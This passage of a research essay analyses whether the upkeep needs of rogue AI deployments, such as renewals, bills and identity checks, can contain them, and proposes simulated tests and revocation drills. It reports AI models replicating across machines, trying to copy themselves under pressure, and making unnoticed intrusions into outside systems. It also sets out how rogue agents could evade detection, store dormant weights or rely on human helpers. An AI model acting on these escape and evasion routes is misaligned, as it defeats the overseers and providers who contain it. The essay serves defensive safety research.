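The third part tested the whole process. Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started a worm on one of them. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. According to Nolan, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 adds that it reached seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the machines it reached. Claude also spread a model other than itself in Air and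 colleagues' experiments.

Some critics thought the test was too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions that Anthropic had removed some security steps, and Zhou and Freeman call their own tests simplified. Kurtzer is right that the result doesn't show a worm spreading across real homes, but other researchers have tested break-ins, and unlocked machines are a fair way to study what happens afterwards. A more important limit for persistence is that Anthropic was paying for all eight cloud computers and counted each one as soon as a model ran on it.

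One of the study's results is relevant to upkeep. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. If notes helped as much with renewals, a long-lived line of copies could become much more reliable than its first member. However, the notes describe the setup task directly, and the copy reads them just when it needs them. For a domain name that expires in eleven months, a copy would have to find the note at the right time.

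Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. 虎嗅网 explains that this forecast extends a trend in a general index of AI ability, and cautions that scores on the index don't translate directly into success at attacks. The index would be an even less direct guide to whether a model pays its bills.

### What each test covers

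In the table, "supplied" means the researchers provided the dependency, and "left out" means the task gave the agent nothing to do about it.

| Test | Certificate and domain name | API key | Account | Bills | Quota | How long a run lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Left out, except in developing the web browser | Supplied | Mostly supplied, with some sign-ups | Supplied card or account | Supplied | Until the agent finished or got stuck |
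| AISI's replication tasks | Not among the published examples | Not among the published examples | Simplified identity checks | Simplified purchase of computing power | Not among the published examples | One task at a time |
| Fudan University | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Until a copy ran |
| SOCK | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Five short tasks |
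| Air and colleagues | Left out | Supplied to Claude and GPT | Supplied | Researchers paid | Supplied | 2 hours 41 minutes for the longest chain |
| Guan and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | 7 days |
| Zhou and Freeman | Left out | Left out | Supplied | Anthropic paid | Supplied | Until the copies ran or the trial failed |

Some rows are empty because the dependency doesn't apply. A worm on hijacked machines doesn't need an account or a quota, so Guan and colleagues left out little that their worm would have faced. Their design doesn't show how long the copies would last over months as owners restart, update and replace their machines. The gap is much larger for a model on rented machines, because accounts and bills are most of what it has to maintain. The tests of business skills don't test this upkeep, since people handled the accounts there too.

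### Why researchers leave out renewals

The most obvious obstacle to testing upkeep is the time it takes. A monthly bill takes a month to arrive, and a client such as Certbot first renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days. The model may be out of date before the test ends. A one-year test that began when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 would have ended three months after Opus 4.6 came out, and few people would still have been interested in the results.

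A real-time test would also be expensive for the amount of data it produced. Renting eight H100s from Jarvislabs for a year would cost about $244,000, and a deployment with 26 upkeep events in that time would yield 26 observations, at about $9,400 each. Researchers would spend most of the money on days when no upkeep was due. A test of coding or hacking produces a result within hours, and researchers can repeat it the same day.

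Providers' rules make the most interesting events the hardest to test. Suppose researchers want to see how an agent responds when a cloud provider asks it to prove its identity again. If the agent passes the request to the researchers, who really are the customer, the check is easy and they learn little about how a rogue model would fare. If it pretends to be somebody else, the researchers are deceiving a real company, which would breach the terms of service and might be a crime. They could also lose the accounts they use for the rest of their work.

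These tests can also harm other people. Kinniment and colleagues had human overseers check actions that would affect the outside world, and sometimes simulate the result. In the phishing task, the overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves and replied as the targeted student. Guan and colleagues went further by running the worm on a virtual network whose controls it couldn't change, avoiding improvements that would only have made it harder to detect, and seeking advice from their university and the Canadian government. The AISI incident of July 2026 shows the risk of giving agents under test open internet access.

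Sealing the test network protects outsiders but also cuts the agent off from the companies that impose upkeep. No bank can decline its card and no registrar can suspend its domain name unless the researchers simulate them. An overseer who checks every outgoing action could let the agent deal with real companies, but someone would have to be available to do this for a year.

AI companies also have less reason to pay for such a test now. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for dangerous abilities, originally listed autonomous replication as one that would trigger its stricter ASL-3 protections. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't require those protections, and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so model releases no longer depend on it. Anthropic's October study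 shows that some interest remains, but a company is more likely to fund a slow and costly test if a release depends on the result.

### A simulated year of upkeep

Most of these obstacles come from using real companies and real time, and a simulation needs neither. Vending-Bench already compresses a year of business into a few thousand messages. A similar test of upkeep could work as follows:

1. Researchers build a closed network with imitations of a certificate authority, a registrar, two cloud providers, a model provider, a bank and an email service. Some of the parts exist already. Let's Encrypt, for example, publishes a small certificate server for testing.
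2. They give the agent a working online service with a few simulated customers, some money and the accounts it needs. The instruction is to keep the service available for as long as possible.
3. The agent works in sessions. At the end of each one, it decides when the next should start. The simulated clock jumps to that time, and everything due in between happens.
4. Each session begins with an empty context. The agent has only its files and its inbox to tell it what it was doing.
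5. The run ends when the service has failed in a way that the agent can no longer repair, or after one simulated year.

The third step matters most, because software that woke the agent whenever a bill arrived would be doing part of the agent's job. If an agent chooses to sleep for six weeks and its certificate expires in that time, it should discover this only when it wakes. The customers matter too, because an agent with nothing else to do could spend the whole simulated year reading its list of deadlines. Answering complaints and fixing small faults would fill its time and its context, as in a real business.

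The 26 ordinary events in the earlier calculation would make a reasonable schedule. Some would go smoothly, and others would include a problem that real operators have faced.

| Event | Complication | What the agent would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate renewal | The new certificate arrives, but the server keeps sending the old one. | Check the service from outside and reload the server. |
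| Key rotation | One forgotten program still uses the old key. | Find the program before deleting the key, or work out afterwards why it stopped. |
| Monthly bill | The bank declines the card. | Read the notice and pay another way before the provider suspends the account. |
| Domain renewal | The reminder goes to an address that the agent rarely checks. | Find the date in its own notes. |
| Quota | The provider lowers the limit during a busy week. | Reduce the load, ask for an increase or move some of the work. |
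| Identity check | The provider asks for new proof within 14 days. | Give the documents it has, ask its owner for others, or prepare to move. |

A simulated identity check could never show whether an agent would pass a real one, because real providers keep their methods secret, and a test that rewarded convincing forgeries would train agents in fraud. The researchers could instead decide the result of the check in advance. In half the runs, the agent has a fictional owner who replies to email after a day or two and can supply the required documents. In the other half, nobody replies, and the provider closes the account on the fifteenth day whatever the agent sends. These unanswered runs would show whether the agent had kept backups elsewhere and could restore the service under the second provider, where it already has an account.

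A simulation would also show what an agent does when it is about to fail. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and came under operational pressure. Nobody has reported whether an overdue invoice has the same effect. Researchers could test this on a closed network without putting anyone else at risk.

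### Scoring by survival time

The main score would be how long the service lasted. Some runs would still be going when the year ended, so the researchers would know only that those runs lasted at least 12 months. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they use a *survival curve*, which shows the share still alive at each point in time. If one of 12 runs failed in March, two in June and one in October, the curve would fall from 100 per cent to 92, then 75, then 67.

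The researchers should also record each event, because survival time alone doesn't distinguish *p*, the success rate per event, from *r*, the share of failures repaired. An agent that never forgets a deadline but can't diagnose a fault might last as long as one that often forgets deadlines but repairs every failure. Better diagnostic tools would help the first agent, and a better calendar would help the second.

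Even a small test could distinguish a poor agent from a good one. With no repairs, about 3 of 12 runs would survive the year if *p* were 95 per cent, and about 9 if it were 99 per cent. Twelve runs without a mistake would contain 312 events, just enough to show a success rate of at least 99 per cent. Showing a rate of at least 99.9 per cent would take about 116 such runs.

That would be affordable. An agent that used 50,000 tokens in one session per simulated day would use about 18 million tokens in a simulated year. At $1 per million tokens, the larger test of 116 runs would cost about $2,100 and the smaller one about $220. The most expensive models might cost ten times as much, which is less than a tenth of the price of renting eight GPUs for one real year.

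The same setup could measure β, the share of failure risk that comes from shared causes, instead of relying on the guess of 5 per cent. Researchers could run ten copies of an agent on one account, then ten on separate accounts, then ten built on different models, and count how often all ten failed together. This would give a measured value of β for each arrangement.

### Checking the simulation against real services

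An agent may behave differently if it knows that the year is simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and began to treat ordinary setbacks as traps. An agent that expected a trick in every email would probably check its deadlines far more often than outside a test, which would make its score too high. Researchers could reduce the problem by including long stretches when nothing goes wrong, though they probably couldn't remove it.

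The simulation would also make upkeep look easier than it is, because the imitation companies would be simpler than real ones. A designer can include a declined card or a changed form, but not a failure that nobody has thought of, such as the drives that stopped after 40,000 hours.

A small trial with real services could show how large the difference is, and the researchers could stay within every provider's rules by holding the accounts themselves. Some deadlines are short enough to test without a simulated clock. Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates come up for renewal about every three days, or roughly ten times a month. If the prepaid balance covers only a week of hosting, the agent has to add funds about four times a month. Temporary cloud credentials expire within hours.

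A script would handle most of these renewals, so the researchers would have to occasionally break something on their own server, such as the renewal script or a saved password, and measure how long the agent took to notice. Twenty such agents, each running its scaffold on a small server and calling a commercial model, could go through about 600 certificate renewals in three months. If they missed many more renewals than the same agents did in the simulation, the simulated survival times would be too long, and the researchers could use the difference to correct those times.

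## Whether upkeep dependencies amount to containment

A good simulation could show how long a particular model keeps a service running. Whether anyone can count on upkeep to contain a rogue model also depends on what cloud companies, banks and developers would do about one. The argument for counting on it has four steps:

1. A rogue deployment can't persist without continuing upkeep.
2. Outside parties control everything it has to renew, pay for or prove.
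3. Sooner or later it will miss a deadline, or one of those parties will notice it.
4. It therefore won't last, or at least won't grow.

People disagree about how much containment should achieve. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the word to mean halting an incident already under way. In this sense, a contained AI system may still exist, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Gruetzemacher would halt the system by cutting off its *survival dependencies*, which include data centres, networks and power supplies. Upkeep dependencies are much smaller targets, because closing one cloud account affects one customer, while shutting down a data centre can affect thousands.

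A rogue AI's access lapses if it misses a deadline and may be revoked if it attracts attention. As AI improves, models become less likely to miss deadlines. The effect on detection is less certain, because a more capable model may hide better but also do more that people notice.

### Copies that need little upkeep

A running model always needs somebody to pay for the electricity, but its weights can be stored as a file on somebody else's disk for years with almost no upkeep. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides its weights across many consumer devices before the authorities contain it, then starts up again once they relax their measures. This would take long-term planning and considerable skill at hacking or persuasion, and the restarted model might be extremely slow.

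A dormant copy isn't persistent in the sense of staying in operation, and it needs upkeep again once it restarts. But it does limit what revocation can achieve, because closing an account stops the copy running under it without removing any stored copies. Gruetzemacher therefore treats *threat neutralization*, removing the AI altogether, as a separate step, and warns that lifting containment before then would bring back the original situation.

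A person could also do the upkeep. Some people who worry about rogue AI expect others to deliberately release agents built to survive and spread. A willing helper can sign a contract, pass an identity check and pay by card, so the model would face few of the usual obstacles. The helper is also a weak point, since the police can question them and they can have second thoughts.

On hijacked machines, persistence still needs upkeep, but the owner unknowingly does most of it.

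### Many companies that can each refuse

In each of the four situations, somebody could cut the model off. What would prompt them to do it varies a lot.

| Situation | Who could cut it off | What might prompt them | Main weakness as containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | The cloud provider, or a bank or card company | An unpaid bill, signs of fraud, a complaint | Another provider may accept the same customer |
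| Hijacked machines | The machine's owner | Slow jobs, a high bill, a security alert | The owner is keeping the model running without knowing it |
| Scaffold-only agent | The model provider, the hosting company or a payment company | Harmful requests, unusual spending, a report of a stolen key | The agent may switch to another model |
| Internal rogue deployment | The developer | Monitoring, or computing use that nobody can explain | The deployment has no bills to pay and can look like ordinary work |

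A developer that knows about an internal deployment has nearly complete control over it, but nobody has that kind of control over rented machines. Any one provider can refuse to host the model, but keeping it off rented machines altogether would require every provider to refuse.

Suppose 20 companies rent out suitable servers and each turns away a suspicious customer nine times out of ten. If they decide independently, a customer who tries all 20 has an 88 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one. If each company turns the customer away 99 times out of 100, the chance is still 18 per cent. Sharing information about fraud would lower these chances, because companies would tend to refuse the same customers, but the outcome would still depend more on the least careful host than on the average one.

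Sceptics of the threat concede that it may be hard to stop a rogue agent from earning money through crime, but they expect it to be fairly easy to stop the agent from spending that money on computing. Others reply that this would mean controlling who can rent an ordinary eight-GPU server, and some companies now rent these out without asking for identification. Large numbers of GPUs are also in gaming computers and private offices, outside any cloud provider's control. For now, the evidence suggests that restricting a rogue agent's access to computing would not be easy.

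Gruetzemacher similarly argues that, in much larger emergencies, shutting down clusters of computers works only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which they would have to check first. A capable model might be easiest to stop during what Gruetzemacher calls the *self-exfiltration window*, the short period after an escape when it still depends on a few identifiable computers and has no backups. Closing a single account would also disrupt the model most during this period. By contrast, a large population of agents spread across clouds and consumer devices would be difficult to remove completely, even if each agent were unsophisticated.

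Payment companies come closer to a shared control point, because a few of them process most online purchases. Some websites and app stores have removed legal sexual content after pressure from payment processors. The same companies could press hosts to check their customers, though this wouldn't affect hosts that take only cryptocurrency.

### Whether anyone would notice

Every payment and renewal leaves a record, but most are automatic and look like other customers'. A provider has little reason to examine a customer who pays on time. The deployment is more likely to attract attention through what it does with the server, such as sending spam or breaking into other machines.

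Even a developer can overlook what its own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. The fourth intrusion took place in January, but the scan had missed some tests with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the case only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

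It therefore took about seven months to find an intrusion that was already in the company's own records. Anthropic then searched far more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and found the same four cases and no others as serious. A thorough search can evidently work once someone decides to do one. But a cloud provider would have much less to search, because it doesn't normally receive transcripts of what its customers' models are doing. However, a deployment that ran for a year would give people more chances to notice it than a brief intrusion does.

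Sceptics also argue that the more work rogue agents did, the easier they would be to detect. Others answer that the agents could operate as dozens or hundreds of small groups with separate accounts and methods, and point out that governments have rarely eliminated every member of a hacker network or insurgency. Both arguments are reasonable. Separating the groups makes it harder to trace one from another, but it also creates more accounts and identities to maintain and prevents the groups from sharing money or warnings freely.

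### What a provider would do about a paying customer

Suppose a developer learns that a copy of its model is running on AWS and asks Amazon to shut it down. People who doubt that this would work argue that Amazon might lack the evidence or authority to act, or might act too slowly.

Evidence seems to be the most serious problem. Amazon can easily prove that a bill is unpaid, but a claim that a paying customer is an escaped AI is unusual and could come from a prankster or a competitor. If the model's weights were secret, the developer could help Amazon recognise them, but someone would still have to inspect the customer's disks. If the deployment used an openly available model, finding the weights would prove very little, because thousands of lawful customers run the same file.

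Lack of authority to shut down a rogue model is probably less of a problem than the doubters suggest. Cloud contracts generally let the provider suspend an account that breaks the law, threatens other users or has false details. These terms would clearly cover a model that hacks or commits fraud, and national security agencies have long experience with botnets and foreign hackers. The case is harder if the model pays its bills, sells honest work and has a cooperative person or company as the account holder. Some legal scholars argue that American law already permits a company with no human members, which might let a model operate lawfully under a company's name, but that theory is largely untested. Even so, a cloud provider can usually choose its customers, and few would want the publicity of hosting an escaped AI.

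Companies cut off access faster when nobody has to make a judgement. Google's automated systems suspended Railway quickly, but by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI took about two weeks to get from first revoking the agents' credentials to the end of the test, even though it owned the accounts and ran the models. A request from one company to another, perhaps in a different country, could easily take longer. Copying a small model takes less than an hour.

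All three obstacles are smaller for a scaffold-only agent, because its model provider can read the requests, subject to its privacy terms, and can disable the account without asking anyone. The obstacles hardly arise for an internal deployment, because the developer is both the investigator and the owner. Most owners of hijacked machines would gladly remove the intruder if told about it, but investigators would have to find and warn every owner, as they do with botnets.

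### Surviving without growing

A model that evaded its pursuers might still remain small. Sceptics expect rogue agents to operate at the margins of society, constantly evading detection and competing for computing with customers who have more money and no need to hide. In this argument, an agent's ability relative to its rivals matters more than its absolute ability. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have made a fortune with it, but a business built on GPT-3 today would lose to anyone with a current model.

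The difference in resources is enormous. A hundred eight-GPU servers would cost about $24 million a year at Jarvislabs' price. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes deals for $500 billion in computing. Even spread over ten years, those deals would cost about 2,000 times as much a year as the servers.

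The competition argument is strongest for a model on rented machines, because the model has to earn the rent. It is weaker for a model on hijacked machines, because the owners pay for the computing. A scaffold-only agent may be using the same commercial model as its lawful competitors, so its work need not be worse, but it would still have trouble opening accounts and building a reputation. An internal deployment doesn't have to compete for customers.

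Many people who take rogue agents seriously accept much of this. They expect the world to keep rogue agents away from most GPUs, and some don't think the ability to survive would be enough for a takeover. They argue only that roughly human-level agents might be hard to eliminate, even with a serious effort. The sceptics mostly deny that a small surviving population would be very dangerous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether containment requires removing every rogue agent or just limiting their numbers and resources.

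A small population of rogue agents matters partly because it might grow later. If governments persuaded AI companies to slow down, rogue agents might keep improving and narrow the gap. Restricting rogue agents' computing seems harder than slowing down the companies, though sceptics argue that a world able to agree on one could also agree on the other. A slowdown would involve a few companies with huge, easily identified data centres, while cutting off every rogue agent could involve thousands of hosts and perhaps millions of privately owned machines.

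A deployment also doesn't need to last long to do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside its systems for about two and a half days. In the earlier example of an agent that handles 95 per cent of its upkeep events correctly, failed upkeep ends about three in four deployments within a year but only one in 40 within a week. So upkeep is a poor defence against anything a model can finish quickly, but a better one against plans that need many months of work or steadily increasing resources.

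### Friction, revocation and checks designed for the purpose

Calling all upkeep dependencies containment obscures how differently they can work. Card expiry dates and certificate renewals are *accidental friction*, since nobody designed them to stop an AI model. This friction weakens as models improve and companies automate the work. Google, Visa and others are removing more of it on purpose, because their customers want agents that can buy things without constant help.

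Deliberately making upkeep harder would do more harm than good, because it would mostly burden lawful users who still do the work by hand. A rogue agent could automate its certificate renewals with the same free software that companies use.

People can also shut down a deployment by deliberately revoking something it depends on for upkeep. This works against a very reliable model as well as a careless one, provided that someone has identified the deployment. Revocation does little harm to lawful users when it hits the right account. The harm comes from mistakes, as Railway's customers found, and from cases where nobody knows exactly what to shut down.

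Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes that show how quickly the cost can rise:

| Class | Typical measures | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Limited, at most one facility |
| 1 | Shutting down clusters or cloud regions, cutting network links | Serious disruption to infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

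Closing a rogue deployment's account belongs in Class 0. The framework allows for the possibility that authorities can't identify every rogue system and might have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. The records that upkeep creates are valuable mainly because they could prevent this. An investigator who can link a model to an account, a payment card and a server doesn't need to disconnect a whole region.

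Gruetzemacher also recommends different measures for accidents and for hostile systems. Automatic *circuit breakers*, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, suit accidents because they slow events down and are easy to reset. Against an AI that is resisting, people would have to authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the AI was no longer a threat. Ordinary billing systems behave more like circuit breakers. They suspend a customer automatically and restore service once the customer pays, which would be the wrong response to a hostile AI.

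A third option is a *purpose-built control*, such as a know-your-customer check meant to detect or exclude rogue AI. Unlike the existing American proposals, the check would have to cover domestic customers and small orders. It would also have to apply to smaller hosts, be repeated periodically, and confirm that the person named on the account knows the account exists.

Such a check would affect many innocent people. Suppose a cloud provider has a million customers, ten of which are rogue deployments, and its check catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one lawful customer in 200. It would flag about 5,000 lawful customers, and only one flagged account in 560 would be rogue. If an employee spent half an hour on each account, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year, which a large company could afford. Automatically suspending every flagged account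 would be far more harmful, because it could take thousands of businesses offline.

Checking only customers who rent GPUs would reduce the burden. If they made up 5 per cent of the total, the provider would wrongly flag about 250 customers. Some lawful customers would still lack suitable documents or have good reasons to keep their identity private, and small hosts would find it harder to cover the staff costs. The check would be most useful against deployments on rented machines. It would not affect deployments on hijacked or internal machines, and it would stop a scaffold-only agent only if the model providers or the agent's hosting company took part. A person who willingly let the model use their name could also defeat the check.

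Less expensive preparation would also help with revocation. Developers and cloud providers could agree in advance on whom to call, what evidence to send and how to preserve the files of a suspended account. They could also keep a suspected rogue account closed even if someone pays its overdue bill. Lawful customers would hardly notice these measures unless a provider closed an account by mistake, in which case they would need a quick way to appeal to a person.

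### Upkeep in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could use upkeep in a safety case by arguing that its model can't keep itself running, or that other companies would cut the model off. Tests of the model could support the first claim, but only tests of the other companies could show how they would respond.

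Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public attempt by a developer to argue that the risk from its own models is low. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation, and a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. METR (2026) also lists the first of these among the eight in its March review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6.

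Anthropic treats both kinds of rogue deployment as irreversible threats and argues that it would probably mitigate them before they caused catastrophic harm. The eight main claims in its report are mostly about whether the models are misaligned, whether they could hide it, and whether Anthropic could prevent the resulting harm, and none is that an escaped copy would struggle to stay online. The report argues that current models would have to get too many things right to carry out a catastrophic plan, and upkeep could be one of them. But the safeguards it describes, such as security for the weights, sandboxes and software that blocks suspicious actions, mostly apply before an escape. Anthropic is right to put them first, since it controls its own sandboxes but not what a host in another country does.

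METR's assessment of that report shows why accidental friction would add so little. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

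The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume because of some examples it had left out of the public version.

A safety case is more convincing when its layers of protection don't all fail for the same reason. "The model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe" and "the model would make a mistake with its upkeep" both rely on the model's capabilities being limited. A more capable model could undermine both at once, so a developer who listed them as separate protections would be counting much of the same evidence twice. Revocation by an outside company could be a more independent layer, but no developer has shown how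 reliably or quickly it would happen.

Arguments that rest on models' limited capabilities also need frequent updates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, says that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that same month that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. A model that can run long research projects has had to learn some of the skills that upkeep requires, though research ability isn't the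 same as skill at upkeep.

A lack of known incidents isn't enough to fill the gap. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model was responsible for the January intrusion that Anthropic discovered only in August. The intrusion happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR knew about public use, but it shows that a serious event can go unrecognised for months. A quiet rogue deployment with its bills paid would be harder still to find.

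Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone simply to audit companies' safety claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely state their claims in a way that outsiders can clearly verify. Upkeep is a partial exception, because researchers can count missed renewals and time how long a provider takes to close an account. These measurements would not show whether the model wanted to escape, but they could make one part of the argument much less dependent on opinion.

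If tests clearly showed that a model couldn't avoid being shut down after an escape, some of those who worry most about rogue agents would count this as a fairly strong argument that it posed little threat as an independent agent. The argument wouldn't cover sabotage inside the developer's own systems, where the model already has computing power and access.

A developer who wanted to rely on upkeep would therefore need to make a specific claim, for example that a particular model would probably lose its rented servers within six months. It could support this with a simulated year of upkeep, checks against real services and tests of how well the model repairs its failures. The claim would apply only to that model and scaffold, and the developer would need separate arguments about hijacked machines, human helpers and harm done in less than six months. It should also assume that the model starts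 with some money, since an escaped copy might steal it.

The developer would need to practise revocation before relying on it. With a cloud provider's agreement, the developer could run a harmless agent under an ordinary account, tell only a few managers, and send the abuse team the evidence that a real investigation might produce. The exercise would measure how long the team took to find the account, decide what to do and stop every copy. Repeating it on a weekend, with copies at two providers, would give a more realistic figure than one exercise during office hours.

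Anthropic's own policy doesn't require it to meet such a standard. In a list reproduced by Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks from the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a failed revocation exercise might lead to better procedures but wouldn't necessarily delay a model.
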